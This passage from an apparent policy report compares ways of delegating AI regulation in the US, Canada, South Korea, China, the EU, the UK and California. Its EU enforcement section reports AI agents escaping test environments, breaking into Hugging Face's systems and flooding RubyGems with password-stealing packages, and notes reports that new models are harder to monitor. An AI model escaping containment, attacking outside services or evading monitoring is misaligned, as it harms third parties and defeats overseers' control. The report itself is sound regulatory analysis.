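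"To keep them safe" is a vague purpose, but it might survive a constitutional challenge. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give away its power to legislate, so it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court kept this undemanding test by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) describes the dispute over a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Congress had set no maximum for what the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could collect from telecommunications companies, but it had required funding "sufficient" for the programmes, and the Court read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

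The justices also stressed that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. An AI statute would be safer if it named the harms it aimed to prevent and allowed only the measures needed to prevent them. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggests that the Court kept the old test because *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine already address its concerns about excessive delegation. If so, courts are more likely to strike down an AI rule over vague definitions or unstated powers than over a vague purpose.

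Congress might also want developers or a standards body to write the tests, since they have more technical knowledge than most officials. Congress can ask them for proposals, but cannot give them unsupervised power over other companies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and mine workers set wages and hours for their whole district. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court added that requiring an agency's consent to a private body's proposals is enough, even if the agency gives it readily.

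Private enforcement is on less certain legal ground. Congress authorised a private authority to propose and enforce safety and doping rules in horse racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In a June 2026 opinion published by FindLaw, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit accepted the authority's rulemaking role because the FTC could override it, but struck down its powers to investigate and fine companies. The Sixth Circuit upheld similar powers because the FTC could review penalties and tighten its supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and as of 8 September the Court had not decided whether to do so.

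Until that conflict is resolved, a cautious AI statute would let private experts propose standards and audit developers but leave investigations and penalties to the agency. It would also require the agency to approve each revision of a private standard, because a clause that automatically made every new edition binding would invite a legal challenge.

Finally, Congress can no longer assume that a commission will be independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress cannot stop the president from firing FTC commissioners without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors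 because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

Congress could still require the Senate to confirm the commission's members, or require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. Such rules would make it harder for a president to push a decision through, but easier for a president to block one. After President Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members left to decide cases.

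A clause drafted with these rulings in mind might read: *The Commission shall define "frontier model" and may revise the definition, including the measures it uses. It may require tests, inspect records and prohibit a release where necessary to prevent mass casualties. It may adopt, change or reject standards that private bodies propose.* This version is much easier to defend than the original, but it may be harder to pass because members of Congress would have to vote openly on whether officials should be able to stop a model's release.

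### Canada leaves out who is covered

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have required companies responsible for a "high-impact system" to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor their precautions, keep records, and notify the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause material harm. But AIDA left it to future regulations to set out which systems counted as high-impact, how companies should assess risks, and how the administrative penalties would work.

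Members of Parliament therefore had to debate the duties without knowing which companies would have them. A company that broke its duties could be prosecuted and fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, with higher limits for the worst offences.

Academics and civil society groups criticised the missing definitions and the lack of public consultation before the bill appeared. They also objected to the choice of regulator. The innovation minister, whose job included promoting the AI industry, would have enforced the Act with help from a commissioner in the same department.

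In a companion document published in March 2023, the government said it expected the first regulations to take two years after the bill passed: six months of consultation, a year of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft, and three months before the rules took effect. Even if Parliament had approved AIDA at once, companies would have waited until 2025 to learn their exact duties.

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, proposed amendments in late 2023 that listed seven classes of high-impact system, including systems used in hiring, health care and policing, and added separate duties for general-purpose AI. The government could evidently have settled some of these questions in the original bill. A House of Commons committee began examining Bill C-27 clause by clause in 2024, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, before the committee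 had finished.

Delegation was only part of the reason for AIDA's failure. The privacy reforms were also contentious, and the session ended because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau was resigning. But the missing definitions were easy for opponents to criticize, and they took up time that the committee could have spent on the substance. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would put less emphasis on regulation. The voluntary code on generative AI, which the government had introduced in 2023 as a temporary measure until the law was in place, remained after the bill failed.

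SB 1047 would have avoided Canada's main problem by including a compute threshold that applied until the agency replaced it. Companies would have known from the start whether the law covered them, even if the agency's regulation was late.

### South Korea sets a date and writes a decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 and set a start date of 22 January 2026. The Act names many of the fields in which AI can count as high-impact, including energy, health care, hiring and lending. It also requires developers of models above a certain size to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to set up a system for responding to safety incidents. The threshold is in a presidential decree, a binding order that the president and cabinet can issue without a vote in the Assembly.

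The science ministry released a draft decree in September 2025, held a formal consultation late that year, and completed the decree in January 2026, shortly before the Act took effect. The fixed start date worked much like the timetables that Congress and the courts gave OSHA. It also left companies very little time to comply once they knew the final details.

The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, but added conditions about how advanced the model is and how much it could affect people's lives and rights. Officials reportedly acknowledged that no existing model met all the conditions when the Act took effect. The benefit of delegation is that the government can relax those conditions without returning to the National Assembly. But the same power let it start with criteria so strict that the Act's main safety duty applied to no one.

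The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. If a developer breaches the safety duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only for ignoring the order. The grace period is reasonable given how late the decree arrived, but it means the Act's first year provides no evidence about whether fines of this size change what developers do.

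South Korea nevertheless avoided Canada's worst mistake, because its legislators voted on a list of high-impact uses and a date. The ministry therefore had less to decide and could not postpone the decision indefinitely.

### China regulates through agencies and standards

China has no general AI statute. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issues binding measures with other agencies under broader laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. It published draft measures for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version requires companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. This is a more realistic duty for systems that make mistakes.

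Technical standards add the detail. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a document that calls for companies to manually check at least 4,000 samples of training data, keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The document is formally guidance, but companies have good reason to follow it because officials assess generative AI services before the public can use them.

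These rules mainly concern illegal or politically sensitive content, discrimination and privacy, so they provide little evidence about how to regulate catastrophic risks. But they show how quickly an agency can write detailed requirements when few people can obstruct it. Chinese courts do not hear lawsuits that directly challenge such measures, and no opposition party can try to vote them down. A democratic government could copy China's use of technical standards, but it could not match this speed without giving up much of the public's ability to object.

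### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

In November 2021 two House of Lords committees set out the democratic case against statutes like AIDA. Their reports, *Democracy Denied?* and *Government by Diktat*, argued that successive governments had shifted power from Parliament to ministers. The committees especially criticised skeleton bills, which contain so little policy that almost everything depends on later regulations. Members cannot properly examine such a bill because the important decisions are missing, and they usually cannot amend those decisions when they arrive in a statutory instrument.

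Another Lords committee, the Constitution Committee, objected in 2018 to ministers seeking powers simply because they had not yet decided on a policy. That objection poses a problem for those who, like Schuett and colleagues, want AI law to start with broad principles and add detail later because safety practices are still unsettled.

The objection to delegation is strongest when the undecided question is political. Regulators can learn from experience which tests detect dangerous capabilities, so legislators lose little by letting them choose the tests. But further research will not settle how much risk the public should accept, or whether officials should be able to stop a profitable product. If a legislature leaves those questions open, unelected officials end up making a choice about values.

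Defenders of delegation reply that legislatures remain in control because they set the purpose and limits of each power, and can reject regulations or repeal the power. Scrutiny can also improve a bill before it passes. When the British government introduced what became the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, the Lords committee on delegated powers criticised it as skeleton legislation. The government then added a duty to consult and required Parliament's approval for more of the regulations.

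A legislature's power to veto regulations is a weaker safeguard than the purposes and limits it sets in the statute. Members of the British Parliament seldom use this power, partly because rejecting a whole instrument over one bad clause may leave a gap in the law. Congress can cancel a new federal rule by passing a resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and has little reason to sign it if his own administration supports the rule. In 2001, soon after a new president took office, Congress cancelled an OSHA ergonomics standard that had taken more than eight years to produce.

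*Slaughter* makes it riskier for Congress to delegate power. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back from agencies that the president now controls. Congress could reduce this risk by giving an AI regulator's powers an expiry date, so that the president would need Congress's agreement to keep them. But useful safety rules could then lapse simply because Congress was deadlocked.

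## How does the European Union back a voluntary code with law?

The EU's most detailed requirements for frontier developers are in a voluntary code of practice that no legislature voted on. The code describes one way to meet the few short, binding duties that companies have under the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024.

### What each text can make a company do

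Article 53 of the Act sets four duties for every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (European Commission, *Article 53*). The company must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to businesses that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Companies that release a model openly are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

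A systemic risk is a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could do widespread damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 also requires companies with such models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from attack. Several other instruments can add detail to both articles.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal effect |
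|---|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55 | Parliament and Council | Bind every company they cover |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Binding; can change the lists of required documentation and the compute threshold |
| Implementing act | Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding; under Article 56 as enacted in 2024, can give a code "general validity" or replace a failed code with common rules |
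| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process run by the Commission's AI Office | Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, but it is not conclusive evidence |
| Guidelines | Commission | Explain how the Commission will interpret the Act, but bind neither companies nor courts |

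Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard is ready. In early 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models, so companies had no way to get more legal certainty than the code offers.

Late standards have also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments left Article 53 unchanged but gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Officials can inspect the company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act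 Investigatory Powers*.

The Commission's strongest power over the code is to give it general validity, which might leave companies no other accepted way to comply. It has not used that power. Instead, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the code as adequate in August 2025, and signatories have relied on it since. The possibility of common rules still gave companies a reason to help write a code they could accept.

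The AI Office itself wrote the template for summarising training data. Every company covered by Article 53 has to use it, whether or not the company signed the code.

### From one sentence to a checklist

Article 55 sets out the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in one sentence. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the duty covers risks from developing, selling or using a model. It does not specify how a company should measure those risks, how much risk is too much, or who in the company is responsible.

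The code's Safety and Security chapter expands the duty into ten commitments that cover the whole risk management cycle. A signatory also sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release and keeps monitoring the model afterwards.

Commitment 8 shows how much the code adds. It covers who within a company manages systemic risk, which Article 55 does not mention. The company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it (managing a particular risk day to day), supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and checking independently that the whole arrangement works. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

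The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets the wording of Commitment 8, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

Legislators wrote one sentence of law, independent experts turned part of it into a list of responsibilities, and the Commission published advice on how to apply the list. The company chooses who holds each responsibility and, more importantly, decides how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge that decision under Article 55.

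### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The idea of a code came from France, Germany and Italy, whose governments opposed detailed legal requirements for general-purpose models in November 2023 and proposed mandatory codes of conduct instead. Negotiators added codes of practice to the Act in the final, closed talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office received 427 responses to its first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The Office appointed thirteen unpaid experts to lead four working groups and write the text. Most specialised in computer science or AI governance, and most worked at institutions outside the EU. Unlike European standards bodies, which have to seek consensus, these experts could adopt wording that most participants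 disliked.

The code's first draft, published in November 2024, was 36 pages long. The second, five weeks later, was 66 pages long and included key performance indicators meant to measure whether a company had carried out each commitment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and made the reporting commitments more precise. It contained two commitments for all companies and sixteen for those whose models pose systemic risk.

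The final version of the code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It cut the sixteen commitments to ten and had three separate chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Dropping the indicators made the code easier to update but left the AI Office with fewer fixed measures for judging whether a signatory has met its commitments.

Critics of industry influence have some grounds for concern. Developers met the experts in dedicated workshops. Other participants could send written comments, but their only scheduled live meetings were four large sessions in which few people could speak. The Act partly explains the difference, because Article 56 invites developers to take part in drafting and everyone else to support the process. Developers also know the technology best and are the only ones who have to comply. The experts could meet anyone who asked, but they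 need the AI Office's permission to reveal details of the drafting before July 2030. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out which changes companies asked for.

Meta argued that the code restricted innovation and went beyond the Act. Google signed it despite concerns about the effect of EU rules on innovation. Meta's argument that the code goes beyond the Act is strongest for outside evaluation, which, as CSIS points out, the Act does not require.

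Both criticisms could be right, since companies may have weakened some commitments while the experts added others that legislators had not asked for. Several members of Parliament who had led work on the Act complained of intense lobbying but thought the final text kept the core protections.

### Who signed, and what refusal costs

Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports about 26 signatories at the beginning of August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list had contained 28 names in April. Eight, none of them frontier developers, had since been removed, and one had been added.

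Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supports AI safety. It objected to the copyright chapter as overreach. Because it did not sign the other chapters, xAI must now show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the September list either.

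A company that does not sign the code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the company must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code. The AI Office may also send the company more requests for information and ask more often to test its models.

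Even companies that reject the code have their practices compared with it. Suppose one Meta executive both managed biological risk and checked that the company's safeguards worked. Departing from Commitment 8 in this way would not by itself breach Article 55, but Meta would have to explain in its gap analysis why the arrangement was as good as separating the two jobs.

Signatories get several advantages. The Commission focuses on whether they follow the code rather than asking them to justify their whole approach, and it can take their commitments into account when setting a fine. It also promised not to treat them as having broken the code just because they needed time to carry out every measure.

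The Commission can revise the details of the code without a new statute, and the AI Office has to review the code at least every two years. Companies choose whether to sign each updated version, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Since then, a company that breaches its duties for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

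The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies before EU authorities, so he may have better information. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or discussed compliance informally with the office.

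These requests were a modest first step, but a developer that fails to answer them, or gives misleading answers, can be fined up to the same maximum as for other breaches.

The summer's incidents then became the main test of the new powers. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

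The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

The next step may be a formal investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in December, cites unnamed people who expected the Commission to open proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It had not found a breach or fined anyone. An investigation could provoke a dispute with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

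It is too early to tell whether following the code will protect a company when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. If the Commission concludes that they followed the code and still failed to mitigate a systemic risk, it will have to decide whether to enforce the broader duty in Article 55. A finding against a company that had followed the code would show that the statutory duty can require more than the code does, but it would also make the code less valuable to companies that signed for legal certainty.

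### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

The Commission has to show that the Act applied before it can punish either company. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some lawyers therefore think the Act did not cover the models in these tests.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a different view. The official accepted that the Commission would not apply the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Article 55 offers some support for this view, because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. But a company might reply that this duty applies only to models it has released or plans to release in the EU.

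LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why the Hugging Face attack is a difficult case under the Act. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had released that model to the public on 9 July, shortly before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It would be harder to apply the Act to an attack that involved only internal models.

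Article 55 also requires companies to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for AI systems such as medical software and did not adapt it when they added general-purpose models. It covers deaths and serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects, so a hacking attack that damages none may fall outside the definition.

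The Commission's guidelines and the code are meant to close this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. This reading is sensible, since reporting is meant to tell officials about dangers they cannot see. But neither text binds a court, and a judge could find the Commission's reading of the definition too broad.

Companies may already be using this uncertainty to avoid reporting incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' passwords. LawAI suggests that doubts about the scope of the duty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. It recommends that the Commission clarify its guidelines, extend reporting to near misses that reveal greater systemic risk, and give companies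 some protection when they report. The Commission could make some of these changes quickly through guidelines, but only legislators can change the definition.

### Adaptable detail, or law without a vote?

The argument that the EU has made law without a vote rests mainly on how officials use the code. In Lisbon, Virkkunen told reporters that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That requirement is in the code, not in the Act. If the Commission enforced it against a company that had not signed the code, an optional commitment would become a legal duty without legislators' approval.

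If the Commission had put the same requirement in a delegated act, either Parliament or the Council could have blocked it, but neither had a veto over the code. The AI Office consulted members of Parliament during the drafting, and the AI Board gave the member states a say in the adequacy assessment, but consultation is a weaker safeguard than a vote. It is also unclear whom voters should hold responsible for a bad commitment, since the experts wrote it, companies signed it and the Commission accepted it.

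Meta is still free to reject the code and defend its own methods. If Meta and the Commission disagree about what Article 55 means, EU judges decide. These protections for companies are substantial, but using them takes time and money, which a small developer may not have.

Facebook, Google, Twitter and others adopted the EU's code on disinformation in 2018 as a purely voluntary text, four years before the Digital Services Act required the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories strengthened the code in 2022, and Twitter left in 2023. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised it as a code of conduct under the Act. Since July 2025 independent auditors have had to check whether the largest platforms that signed it keep their commitments.

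Some companies reduced their commitments as the code gained legal weight. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would drop the commitments on fact-checking. Frontier developers could do the same when the AI Office asks them to sign a revised code. They would gain less from this, because they would still have to show that they met Article 55, whereas no EU law specifically requires platforms to pay for fact-checking.

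On balance, the AI Act combines binding duties with adaptable detail better than a voluntary code or a statute alone would. Unlike SB 53, it gives a regulator grounds to act against a developer whose own plan is too weak. But the code cannot make up for gaps in the Act, and the Commission should not enforce it as though it could. If the EU wants every frontier developer to use outside evaluators or report every serious hacking incident, its legislators should write those duties into the Act and leave the methods to the code.

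The arrangement also depends on whether anyone can check what companies report. In November 2026 a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of Parliament urged EU leaders to fully enforce the Act and the code. According to Uuk, they warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

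## What can a regulator with few experts do?

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over its test results, but it needs staff who can tell whether the tests were sound. Most governments that want to regulate frontier developers have few such staff. They also know little about what happens inside the companies, lack settled standards for judging them, and have barely begun to enforce their existing laws. A regulatory environment with these four deficits is immature, and each deficit affects statutes, delegated rules and voluntary codes differently.

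A shortage of experts hurts delegated regulation most, because officials have to write the technical rules and keep them up to date. Legislators can get expertise from outside government to pass a statute, as California did with SB 53, which advocacy groups sponsored. A lawyer can check whether a company published its framework on time, but judging whether the framework is adequate takes experts. Companies can run a voluntary code without government experts, but then no official can tell whether the code is worth following.

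A regulator usually needs information before it can write a rule. A statute can help supply that information, since legislators can require incident reports without knowing what the reports will contain. Under a voluntary code, companies decide what outsiders learn.

When standards are unsettled, voluntary codes work best, and a statute that names a particular test works worst because only legislators can replace the test. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, want governments to let industries define their own best practices, though they accept that this works only if companies have the right incentives.

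The lack of an enforcement record makes statutes hard to interpret. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may not help much, because it relies on older laws rather than SB 53. A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, as the Commission has done. A voluntary code never builds an enforcement record because no authority enforces it.

### Bodies that test and bodies that compel

Governments have put much of their AI expertise into institutes that test models but cannot give companies orders. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both depend on companies agreeing to share their models. The EU's AI Office can both test models and compel companies to cooperate.

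| Body | Staff or money | What it can make a developer do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, about 40 of them in AI safety | Hand over documents, give access to a model, reduce a risk or withdraw the model |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, as of 2025 | Nothing |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, for its predecessor | Nothing |
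| Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Large developers share its costs | File a disclosure statement and obey any further reporting rules |
| California's Government Operations Agency | $5–10 million a year, estimated for an early version of its auditor registry | Nothing, but it will be able to approve and remove auditors |

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave the figure for the AI Office in an answer to a member of the European Parliament. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the staff who evaluate models.

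AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 are new, the office would have about 180 staff. But the safety unit is about the same size, so these may be the same people.

By any of these counts, the office is small for its task. The research organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). That is about four times the size of the present safety unit. The EU's 2026 amendments have also added to the office's work.

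The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that for a period in 2025 the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed in December 2024. The office eventually appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, attributes much of the delay to the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match what AI companies offer.

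### Making a small staff go further

A small regulator can start by concentrating on the few companies that build the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI recommends this in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), and expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Dagens PS against focusing only on hacking and loss of control because they are in the news. A team of 40 cannot fully follow both recommendations, because anyone studying escaped agents is unavailable to study other risks, such as manipulation.

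A regulator with few experts can get some of the information and expertise it needs from outsiders. The AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for businesses that build on a developer's model and suspect the developer of breaking the rules. It also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel can formally warn the office about a systemic risk, and the office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

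The office can also let a company propose its own remedy. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the office, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. EU competition officials have long settled cases this way. Officials don't have to design the remedy, but they still have to judge whether it is good enough.

Christoph finds some encouragement in the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and although it fined nobody in the first year, he writes that platforms began to take compliance more seriously. However, the officials involved had years of experience in competition cases and more colleagues than the AI Office's staff have. The AI Office would find it harder to bluff, because developers know roughly how many people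 it has.

### Britain waits for a frontier AI bill

Britain has one of the strongest public teams for testing models, but no law on frontier developers. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper with five principles for AI: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, financial services and data protection, to apply the principles with the powers they already had, rather than putting them in a statute. The government said that once it had seen how the principles worked, it expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider them.

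This made good use of scarce expertise where AI is used in an already regulated industry. The medicines regulator already knows how to judge a device that diagnoses cancer, whether or not it contains AI. In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to build their AI skills and asked the main ones to publish their plans.

Frontier developers fit this arrangement badly, because no existing regulator is responsible for how a company trains a general-purpose model. If a developer's agents escaped from a test in London, the data protection regulator could investigate any leak of personal data, and the police could investigate any crime. But nobody could have required the developer to follow its safety framework beforehand. The AI Security Institute might well have found the weakness, but it could not have ordered the company to fix it.

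Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After it won the election that July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned bills, committed the government to seeking suitable legislation. No bill followed. In 2025 the British press reported that ministers had delayed the legislation, partly to avoid diverging from the Trump administration, and were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

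The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government does not have to accept either recommendation.

A single regulator would put the country's few specialists in one place and give frontier developers one authority to answer to. It would be less useful for medical devices or lending, where knowledge of the industry matters more than knowledge of AI. Parliament could therefore create a new regulator to oversee frontier developers and leave most uses of AI to existing regulators.

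The AI Security Institute is an obvious starting point for a frontier regulator, but companies might be more guarded with it if it could punish them. Parliament could instead give those powers to a separate body and let the institute advise it. The two would have to share information, though, so companies would know that whatever they told the institute might reach the regulator.

### Licensing private regulators

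Governments could also license private organisations to regulate AI companies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and require every AI company to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways of achieving the outcomes. The government would monitor their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve them.

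Officials would then have to understand a few private regulators rather than every developer's methods. But the scheme works only if the government can measure results. That is feasible for frequent harms such as car accidents. If no model causes a catastrophe for five years, however, officials cannot tell whether a private regulator was strict or lucky. They would have to examine its methods, and they lack the experts to do that.

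In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised by the government, check that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that join and meet this standard are protected from civil claims over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and wants several bodies to try different approaches.

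This protection gives developers a strong reason to join, but if a private body wrongly approves weak safeguards and a criminal exploits them, the victim may be unable to recover damages from the developer. Developers also have a reason to choose the most lenient body, which could lead the bodies to compete by lowering their standards. Ball's proposal includes measures to prevent this, but they rely heavily on government oversight, and overseeing competing bodies also takes expertise.

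| | Regulatory markets | Ball's scheme | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer have to take part? | Yes | No | No | No, but from 2029 its auditors for covered audits must be registered |
| Who licenses the verifier? | Government | Government | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency registers auditors |
| Who pays the verifier? | The developer | Presumably the developer, since bodies compete partly on cost | The developer may, at market rates | The developer may, if the pay is reasonable |
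| What does an approved developer get? | Permission to operate | Protection from civil claims over customers' misuse | Evidence that a court can consider | A signed audit report |
| What discourages leniency? | The government checks results and can withdraw licences | Government oversight | Pay cannot depend on the result; the agency can end a designation | Conflict-of-interest rules; the agency can remove auditors |

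### California's two auditing laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two California laws in the table, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 began much closer to Ball's idea. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his paper, sponsored the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces an early version under which the Attorney General would have authorised private bodies for three years at a time. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

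Legislators removed that presumption. A later version of the bill created a seven-member commission to set safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators then dropped the commission too.

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider auditors' technical expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Approved organisations then report every year on their methods and changes in their funding.

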